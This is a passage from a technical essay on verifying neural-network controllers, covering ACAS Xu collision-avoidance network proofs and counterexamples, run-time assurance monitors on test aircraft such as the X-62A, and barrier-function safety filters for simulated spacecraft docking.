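Seven variables describe the state: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a grid of 120 million such states with five scores each. For a state between grid points, the system uses the nearest entry.

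The table is therefore an optimised policy, much like a trained network, and it depends just as heavily on its model. But because the table is finite, a program can check whether the system ever advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder close and straight ahead by reading every relevant entry. This shows exactly what the controller will do in each state, though it doesn't prove that two aircraft never collide, which depends on many advisories in a row.

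The table is too large for the computers already on aircraft, which the designers wanted to use because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes, and thinning out the grid where scores vary smoothly still leaves over 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues estimate that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough. A 100-megabyte decision tree met that limit but gave the wrong advisory in over 6 per cent of states.

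Neural networks compressed the table much further. The research prototype has 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six layers. Together they replace 600 million scores with about 600,000 weights, which take up 2.4 megabytes.

A network can approximate the table's scores accurately and still choose the wrong advisory, because the two best scores in a state are often nearly equal and a small error can reverse their order. When Julian and colleagues trained a network to minimise squared error, it preserved only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for errors that favour a wrong advisory, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency,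 probably because it smooths out artefacts of the grid.

That is good for average performance but makes guarantees harder to give. If the network is allowed to depart from the table because it sometimes does better, agreement with the table no longer defines correctness, and there is no list of the network's advisories to inspect instead.

### Ten properties of a single output

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties the networks should have and presents a program that checks them for every input in a stated range. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

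The program looks for an input that violates the property. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, can determine whether a violation exists for any one on-off pattern of the neurons, but 300 neurons have 2^300 patterns. To delay choosing between them, Reluplex treats the input b and output f of each neuron as separate variables, solves the inequalities without the rule f = ReLU(b), and then repairs the neurons that break the rule. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine all the others.

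This made the checks possible, but those that finished still took about ten days of computing in total. Out of 171 combinations of a property and a network, Katz and colleagues proved 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. Nearly all the violations concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they sometimes keep turning away from a faraway aircraft. Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property, which was too strict.

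By 2026 these checks had become routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 186 of them, with the first four properties tested on all 45 networks and a limit of 116 seconds per check. Three verifiers solved all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. One was α,β-CROWN, the bound-propagation tool used for the quadrotor certificates. Another was Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months by having the language model Claude write the code.

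The 47 violations are easy to confirm, but the 139 positive answers are harder to check because the competition doesn't yet require a proof that other software can verify, though the organisers want to eventually. SobolBox samples inputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as unsound, but the competition gave full credit for 115 of them. The better evidence is that three verifiers using exhaustive methods agree.

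Because sensors are noisy, the true state may lie outside the range for which a property holds. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that an output is safe under random input noise. They tested the method on ACAS Xu networks.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

A verifier usually treats the network as a formula over real numbers, but an aircraft's computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Each neuron adds up dozens of products, and two computers that add them in different orders can get slightly different results. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, the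 difference can change which one the system issues. A property proved for the real-number formula may therefore not hold for the network on board.

The verifier's own arithmetic has the same problem. Exact fractions would avoid it but would make the search at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating point. Their program measures its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. They acknowledge that this check raises confidence in the answer but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

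The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of these discrepancies. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the property is that the output stays at or below 5 for every input up to 1, and the network outputs exactly 5 at 1 and slightly more just above 1. One verifier could correctly prove the property while another returned 1.00005 as a counterexample, and the judges could have marked both correct.

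Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software on an ordinary processor. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but the judges can't use it to overturn another tool's proof. The organisers admit that their reference run is also a rounded calculation. The rule therefore makes borderline verdicts reproducible but doesn't show which answer is mathematically right.

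Rounding error rarely matters for a single advisory, because it changes the choice only when the network scores two options almost equally. It matters more for a claim that a proof covers every input. One way to support that claim is to prove each property with a margin larger than the worst rounding error on the aircraft's computer.

### Searching backwards from a collision

A network could have all ten properties and still cause a collision, because each property concerns one output at one moment, while a collision results from dozens of advisories and how the two aircraft move between advisories. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the closed loop is safe.

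They made the problem as easy for the networks as they reasonably could. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft carrying the system, called the ownship, also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once. The sensors are perfect. The ownship then moves according to

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u

where v is its speed, θ its heading and u one of the five turn rates (−3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second). A real system has to cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

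Simulating forwards from every possible encounter would waste most of the effort on aircraft that never come close, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They also rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, and running the network once per cell reveals everything about its behaviour there, whatever its size or design. The search goes as follows:

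1. Take a small group of collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and choose the advisory in force during the last second.
2. Run the equations of motion backwards by one second to find every state that leads into the group under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on each grid cell that these earlier states touch, trying all five possibilities for the advisory before that. Discard any cell where the output is a different advisory, because the ownship would have flown differently from there.
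4. Repeat with the states that remain. If none remain, the collision is unreachable. If some are more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, an encounter that starts there can end in the collision.

When the search finds a path to a collision, a simulation replays it with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, the program halves the grid spacing and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either certifies the rounded system or finds a real failure of the original one.

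The search began with a coarse grid that divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups. It usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in the replay.

In one failure, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is flying at only 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The two aircraft pass 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this case. Avoiding the failure was physically possible, unlike recovering the pendulum once it leans beyond 30 degrees, since the ownship flies nearly 8,000 feet after the first turn command and needs to change the miss distance by only a few hundred feet.

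In a second, more disturbing failure, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving clear of its path. The starting positions and speeds imply that the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship flew straight on. But while the intruder is still nine nautical miles away, the networks advise a weak right turn, and they keep the ownship turning right for almost a minute. Any one of these advisories might look reasonable by itself, but together they take the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the distance between the two aircraft falls to 254 feet.

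In a third case, with a slow intruder, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the ownship, and the network input representing it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees even though the physical situation barely changes. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

The search covered only the networks, not the original table, so it doesn't show whether compression introduced these failures or the table already had them. The result also concerns an early research prototype.

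### A proof for very fast aircraft

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved that the rounded system has no collisions in this range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found that the original networks allow a collision at 964 feet per second. The aircraft in that case are 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit that counts as a collision.

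The proof is an achievement, but it covers little of what an aircraft would do. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standards for the full ACAS Xu assume ground speeds of up to 600 knots, or 1,013 feet per second. Nearly all of the speeds covered by the proof are higher than that.

Another limitation is that the analysis tests for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close by 2,400 feet between tests, so they could cross the entire 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states can extend the method to continuous time. Finally, the proof applies only to the system with the rounding step, so an aircraft would have to use that step too. This would be easy to arrange but would probably reduce performance slightly.

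Rounding the inputs does avoid most of the floating-point problem, because the search runs the actual network instead of analyzing a formula for it. The analysis therefore already includes the rounding inside the network, provided that the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs.

The backward search is also fast. With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, it proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds, using at most about two hours of processor time. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system with smaller networks needed 227 hours of processor time at the same speeds. But that analysis could include sensor error and pilot delay, which the backward search leaves out.

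### What 1.5 million simulations miss

Before this work, the main safety evidence for the networks was 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. The estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000. Bak and Tran also simulated 1.5 million encounters, but under their own ideal conditions, choosing speeds and directions uniformly at random. They repeated this experiment a hundred times.

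With both aircraft at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 failures on average, or one in 88,000. With a changing height difference, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. These rates show how easily a large random test can miss a failure that a directed search finds in a minute. They don't measure how well the networks handle dangerous encounters, because most random pairs would never have come close to each other.

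The failures found by random simulation were also similar to one another. When the two aircraft were at equal height, the intruder in these failures averaged 998 feet per second and the ownship 133. In 150 million simulations at equal height, no failure had an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 390. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that only very fast intruders were a problem.

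Simulation is still the right tool for estimating average risk, including risks that the idealised proof ignores. But the usual measure is the ratio of near-collisions with the system to near-collisions without it. A system can do well on this measure while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as long as it prevents more. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a system causes such collisions, and whether they are acceptable is partly an ethical question.

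### Storing the network's mistakes

If we treat the table as the definition of correct behaviour, we can correct the network's errors by running it on every grid point and storing the table's advisory wherever the two differ. During flight, the computer checks this small table of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combination, called a Safety Net, gives the correct advisory at every grid point even if the network is badly trained, though the list of corrections is then longer.

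Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built and published Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems related to ACAS X. One gives horizontal advisories, with both aircraft flying at a fixed 200 feet per second, and the other gives vertical advisories. For comparison, the last row of the table below adds the calculated space needed to store the correct advisory for every grid point without a network, at one byte per point.

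| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| One byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB that a full table-based ACAS X would need, though that is a much larger system than the two they built. They report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical. Both would fit in the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. For these two systems, however, a plain list of advisories would be smaller than the Safety Net.

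Part of the excess comes from the storage format, which uses about 280 bytes for each vertical correction. A compact format would shrink the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB, smaller than the plain list. The horizontal networks alone are larger than the plain list for the horizontal system. Compression should matter more at full scale, where each part of ACAS Xu has an estimated 1.2 billion states, but a network for that problem would also have to be larger, and its error rate is unknown.

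The Safety Net also stores less information than the original table. Christensen and colleagues trained the networks to output only the best advisory, without the score for each one, because this leaves fewer errors to correct. But ACAS Xu also uses the scores. It averages them over several possible states when its sensors leave the state uncertain, and it combines the scores for each intruder when there are several. Julian and colleagues had kept the scores accurate for these reasons. Without scores, the Safety Net would need another way to handle both situations.

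The guarantee holds only at grid points. During flight, the computer rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point before consulting the corrections or the network. The rounding can be large, because the horizontal grid's points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and, at distances between 40,000 and 56,000 feet, 8,000 feet apart in distance. An advisory that is correct for the grid point may therefore not be the best one for the aircraft's true position.

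An earlier Safety Net from 2021, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, had a stronger guarantee. Its designers divided the state space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. They stored corrections for every box that failed. The guarantee covers the states between grid points, but only for aircraft at the same height and for one pair of speeds. The networks were also far larger, at 122 megabytes or more.

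Both versions guarantee agreement with a table, so a Safety Net reproduces any dangerous advisory in the table. Proving that the aircraft stay apart would still require analyzing the closed loop. Moving every state to a grid point makes that analysis easier because the controller again has a finite number of inputs, so a backward search like Bak and Tran's needs to run the controller only once per input.

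## Learned autopilots on test aircraft: a trusted monitor that can take over

The proofs for quadrotors and collision avoidance all depend on the network's weights, so engineers have to repeat them whenever the weights change. Run-time assurance needs no proof about the network, because the machine also carries a simpler controller that engineers have verified and a monitor that hands control to that controller before the network can cause harm. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, as a way to upgrade factory software.

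One of their examples is a factory manager who refuses an improved process because the last software change shut the line down. Running the software on several computers and having them vote doesn't solve this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and nothing improves. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Simplex instead lets the new code run the plant as long as its state stays within safe limits, with a trusted backup controller ready to take over. The new code and the backup can issue quite different commands, provided both meet the same safety requirements.

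Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the running controller and insert any bug they liked, and they report that the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. Faulty code could also have kept the backup from running by taking up all the processor's time, so one safeguard gives the backup a higher priority.

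If the design works, only the monitor, the switch and the backup need traceable code, and the learned policy can be opaque.

### When to switch

The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. For the pendulum with the weak motor, this means switching while the state is inside the backup's region of attraction. The path back must also be safe, because a controller that eventually levels an aircraft is useless if the aircraft hits the ground first. Let R be the set of states from which the backup returns to its target without breaking any limit. The learned policy may stay in control only if

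Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R

where x is the current state and Reach(x, τ) contains every state that the plant could get to within a time τ, whatever the learned policy commands. The time τ covers the whole delay between a change in the state and the backup taking effect, including the wait for the next sensor reading.

Suppose an aircraft is diving towards flat ground at speed v and angle γ, and the backup pulls it out along a circular arc with a net acceleration a. The height it needs is

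h = vτ sin γ + (v²/a)(1 − cos γ)

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, with a pull-up of 4 g net of gravity, follows an arc with a radius of about 1,020 metres and loses 137 metres of height. It loses another 100 metres if the pull-up is delayed by one second, so the monitor must act above about 237 metres. Doubling the speed quadruples the height lost in the arc.

This calculation assumes that the aircraft flies straight during the one-second delay, but the learned policy is still in control then. If the policy can push the nose down as hard as the backup can pull it up, the dive steepens to 41 degrees and the height needed rises to about 369 metres. Setting the monitor to that height will interrupt many dives that would have ended safely. A 237-metre setting interrupts fewer, but its guarantee holds only if the learned policy doesn't make the dive worse during the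 delay.

### Three aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has no learned components. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard for run-time assurance, uses ground-collision avoidance as an example and classifies the human pilot as the "unassured function". Even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out.

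Auto GCAS addresses accidents in which an aircraft flies into the ground while under control. DefenceTalk quotes an Air Force tester who counted 34 such accidents involving US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Lockheed Martin, in *Auto GCAS*, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes one of the rescued pilots, a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces.

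This is good evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can rescue an aircraft without information about what has gone wrong in the cockpit. But a count of rescues doesn't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or too late. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths, but this is not a measured crash rate. The record also comes from pilots who rarely fly towards the ground, whereas a learned policy might fly right up to the monitor's limit on every flight.

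In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that kept learning during flight. A certificate obtained in advance is least useful for this kind of network. A conventional controller computed the main commands, and three small networks added corrections for roll, pitch and yaw. To simulate damage, the flight computers froze one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. The networks then adjusted their weights to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired one.

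*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes a system that the pilot could disengage in three ways. An automatic monitor called a floating limiter could also disengage it. The limiter had to allow the large corrections a damaged aircraft needs but still catch a sudden runaway command, so it let corrections move freely inside a window that drifted slowly to follow them. If a correction moved too fast, it reached the edge of the window and the limiter slowed it down. If the correction stayed at the edge, the limiter disengaged the system. Crossing a fixed outer boundary disengaged the system at once.

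The engineers also wanted a monitor for structural loads, because the networks could use control surfaces in unusual combinations that might overstress the airframe. They had a model that predicted 45 loads, but it was too large for the flight computer's memory. Instead, they allowed only manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70 per cent of the design limit and watched the loads from the control room. Bomben and colleagues concluded afterwards that the model would not have been accurate enough to serve as an onboard monitor anyway. Its limits had to be adjusted after its predictions were compared with flight data, and if it had been on board, each adjustment would have required changing and retesting the flight software.

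Two test pilots rated the F-15's handling with and without the networks while flying in formation with another aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that with a frozen stabilator, moving the stick forwards or backwards produced more roll than pitch. The networks generally improved the pitch response, but they made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the motion and amplify it. Burken, Hanson and colleagues give a harsher summary of the early results in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. They write that the networks showed promise when the damage made the aircraft less stable, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed. The floating limiter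 checked only the size and speed of the networks' corrections, so it offered no protection against an oscillation involving the pilot.

The third aircraft, the X-62A, is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA tested machine-learning agents in dogfights. The 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 included engagements with a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the agents independently and never had to do so during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) adds that two pilots monitored the systems and switched between agents. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) noted some differences from the simulations but no major problems.

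In this case the pilots are both the monitor and the backup. The main weakness of this arrangement is that pilots take time to react. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have closed the gap in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had to recognise a bad approach well before they got that close.

The absence of interventions is encouraging, but it is weak statistical evidence. If the agents had needed an intervention on 13 per cent of flights, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of 21 flights without one. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* also reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so the flights didn't test one fixed policy.

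Later flights are less well documented. FlightGlobal describes a May 2024 flight in which neither the Secretary of the Air Force, who sat in the front seat, nor the safety pilot touched the controls. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* reports over 60 flights in total by early 2026, including one in which an agent evaded a simulated missile, and says that no safety pilot has ever used the disengage switch. MiGFlug is a commercial website, and its count is unofficial.

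### What the standard requires

ASTM calls the untrusted part a "complex function" and surrounds it with trusted parts: an input manager that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. A human may serve as the complex function or a recovery function, so both Auto GCAS and the X-62A fit the scheme.

The designer must first work out where the protection applies. ASTM defines this coverage as

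D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

where each D_RF is the set of operating points at which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and each D_M is the set at which a monitor can detect misbehaviour. The aircraft may operate only at points that belong to both unions. Belonging to both isn't quite enough, though, because the monitor could detect the problem at a point where the recovery function no longer has time to fix it. ASTM therefore also requires the designer to quantify every delay, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

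Other requirements cover failures of the trusted parts and jolts when one controller takes over from another. ASTM also advises designers to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, to prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not to use the monitor to excuse a badly designed complex function. In one of ASTM's four scenarios, the backup takes over but cannot keep the aircraft within its limits.

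The standard moves certification work to the trusted parts. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on its revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. If a failure of the learned autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the backup must meet the most demanding level. This is worthwhile only if the monitor and backup are much simpler than the autopilot.

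### What NASA proved

ASTM tells designers what to demonstrate but leaves the proof to them. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, presented in 2024, supply a general proof that a computer has checked. They treat the learned controller as a black box. Let S be the safety property, M the condition under which the black box may stay in control, and G a condition that guarantees a successful handover. The system always satisfies S if

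1. S holds at the start, along with M or G;
2. whenever the black box runs for up to τ between checks of M, S remains true and either M or G holds at the end;
3. from any state where G holds, the backup keeps S true for as long as it runs.

Proving the second condition requires some knowledge of the black box, because no monitor could contain a drone that moved infinitely fast. Slagel and colleagues assume a maximum speed in their three drone examples. In one, the drone has to stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller flies it in a smaller inner circle, and when the drone leaves that circle, the backup turns it around and flies it back to the centre. The ring between the inner circle and the boundary must be as wide as the distance flown in τ, the time between checks, plus the diameter of the tightest turn at top speed. At 28 metres per second, with half a second between checks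 and a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, the ring needs 14 metres for the delay and 112 for the turn.

In another example, a drone follows a leader and brakes if it gets too close. Suppose it can approach the leader at up to 10 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the gap every half second. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before the monitor reacts and by another 10 during braking, so the monitor needs 15 metres on top of the minimum gap. The formula printed in the paper gives only 9.4 metres, and it gives a smaller distance for longer delays. It is probably a misprint of the condition the computer checked, but a monitor built from it would be unsafe. The proof covers the condition in the proof assistant's files, so someone still has to trace the flight software back to those files.

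Slagel and colleagues say they don't address the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry. One is that the proof assumes M is tested on the drone's true state, whereas a real monitor has only sensor readings.

### Can engineers swap the learned part freely?

Run-time assurance is commercially attractive mainly because it is meant to keep safety from depending on the learned controller. ASTM expects designers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The X-62A team already worked this way, and the Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers switched between autonomy algorithms on board in minutes.

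In the theoretical paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues work out when the promise holds. They start with a common practice that breaks it, which is letting a learned planner propose another action whenever the monitor rejects one. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and every proposal is unsafe, the chance that one gets through after k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40 per cent for ten attempts and 92 per cent for fifty. Replacing a policy that makes one proposal with a planner that makes fifty is therefore enough to break the guarantee, even if the planner isn't malicious and the monitor hasn't changed.

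The remedy is to compute the whole set of permitted actions before looking at any proposal. If every action in the set is safe, it doesn't matter how many the planner tries. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of breaking a safety limit is then at most

Γ + Σε_t + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's range of possible states, ε_t is the probability of an error in computing the permitted set at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the verification of the backup. If the monitor computes the set by a fixed, correct procedure, every ε_t is zero. The bound does not depend on the learned part, so engineers can replace that part even in mid-flight, as long as it can reach the controls only through the monitor. The original Simplex design is the special case with one proposal per step and perfect knowledge of the state, where only η remains.

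However, Γ has to hold for every learned policy, including future ones. Engineers often calibrate a sensor's error range on recorded flights, which show the errors only under the policy that was flying. A new policy that banks more steeply may tilt the aircraft to angles at which its altimeter is less accurate. The calibrated error range would then no longer be justified, even though the monitor's code had not changed.

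A more basic problem is that the monitor and the learned policy share sensors. If the altimeter reads 100 metres too high, the monitor in the diving aircraft acts at a true height of 137 metres instead of 237, and the backup cannot keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. The same faulty reading may also have caused the learned policy to dive, in which case the monitor fails just when the aircraft needs it. Sha and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the plant's state to be observable. ASTM's input manager addresses it by checking whether readings are plausible and consistent with each other, and it can combine redundant sensors.

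Better checks help, but Wan and colleagues prove that there is a limit. Take the same dive at two heights. At 400 metres the aircraft can safely continue for another second, while at 300 metres the monitor must switch now. Suppose the sensors are so poor that the probability of any given set of readings differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two heights. A monitor that lets the dive continue at least 95 per cent of the time at 400 metres must then also let it continue at least 85 per cent of the time at 300 metres. In general,

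α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the risk of permitting an unsafe action in one state, β is the risk of blocking the same action in another state where it is safe, and δ measures how well the sensors can tell the two states apart. No algorithm can get around this, because the information isn't there.

A monitor can keep the aircraft safe by switching to the backup whenever the height might be 300 metres, although this also interrupts harmless dives from 400 metres. Uncertainty about the state then reduces performance instead of safety. But this works only if the backup can recover from every state consistent with the sensor readings. If the true height might be 200 metres, switching may already be too late, so the designers have to ensure in advance that the aircraft never reaches such a state.

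### Better backups

Even with perfect sensors, a Simplex system can be needlessly cautious, because the monitor has to use the region that engineers have certified rather than the full region from which the controller can recover. The pendulum's simplest certificate stopped at 7 degrees, although the same controller could recover from almost 30. A learned policy that performs well at 20 degrees would be of no use there, because the monitor would keep taking control from it. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) also criticises existing methods because they design backups without a real-time deadline for the recovery.

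Using several backups can enlarge the region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried this in October 2026 on a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path. They certified a slower backup with a large region and a faster one with a smaller region. The monitor leaves the learned policy in control as long as either backup could recover. They also computed separate regions for different path curvatures, so the monitor only has to account for the bends ahead, not the sharpest bend possible.

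In simulations using the same equations as the certificates, the robot stayed within one metre in all 4,000 runs, even though the main controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. Using both backups gave the main controller slightly more freedom. The robot drifted 0.44 metres on average before the monitor switched, compared with 0.39 metres with the faster backup alone.

The physical robot was more difficult because its wheels slip and its motors take time to respond, and the equations include neither effect. The monitor predicts where the robot will be a short time ahead and switches if no backup could recover from there. In theory, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead is enough. The table gives the largest deviation from the path, in metres, when Jäger and colleagues injected faults on circular tracks.

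| Prediction time | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

At the 0.5-second setting, either backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but the robot exceeded it in three of 43 interventions when both were available. Jäger and colleagues trace the violations to the system switching directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Adding a verified controller made the robot less safe at that setting because each extra switch relies on the model again.

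They then set the prediction time to 0.6 seconds and let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban test track. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs, with about one brief intervention per run. In the earlier circular tests, the monitor's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, well within the 50 available.

This result is useful, but it weakens the promise that networks can be swapped freely. The 0.6 seconds came from trials on the robot, not from the certificate, and the trials covered particular faults at particular speeds. A new network that brakes harder or makes the wheels slip more could need a longer prediction time, so engineers would have to repeat the trials. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip and motor delay in the verified model, which would let engineers calculate the margin instead.

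## Spacecraft docking: filtering each action of a learned policy

A safety filter passes a learned policy's safe commands to the actuators and replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one, so the policy can keep working towards its goal. A monitor that switches to a backup would discard the policy's command completely, even when a slight correction would have been enough. Model-predictive controllers keep a plant within its limits by planning only actions that respect them. A trained network does no such planning, so the filter has to enforce the limits on its commands.

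The US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied filters mainly on simulated spacecraft docking, in which a small active craft (the deputy) approaches a passive one (the chief). The policy learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), earning reward for getting closer and for docking. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that went wrong in 2005, when the DART spacecraft, which flew pre-programmed software, accidentally hit the satellite it was approaching.

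The main limit in these studies is a speed limit that tightens as the deputy gets closer to the chief. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, use

v ≤ 0.2 + 0.0041r

with the speed v in metres per second and the distance r in metres. The deputy may fly at 0.61 m/s when it is 100 metres away, but at only 0.2 m/s on contact.

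### Barrier functions

A filter has to act before the craft reaches a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The filter therefore keeps the state inside a smaller, invariant set, where some available command always preserves safety. Engineers describe this set with a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter enforces

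dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. This implies that h(t) is always at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a state that starts inside the set never leaves it.

Suppose the deputy is moving straight towards the chief and can brake at up to a = 0.05 m/s². Ignoring orbital motion, its stopping distance is v²/(2a), so it can stop in time exactly when

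h = 2ar − v² ≥ 0

If the craft brakes at a rate u, the distance falls at the rate v and the speed at the rate u. This gives dh/dt = 2v(u − a), and the filter's condition becomes

u ≥ a − αh/(2v)

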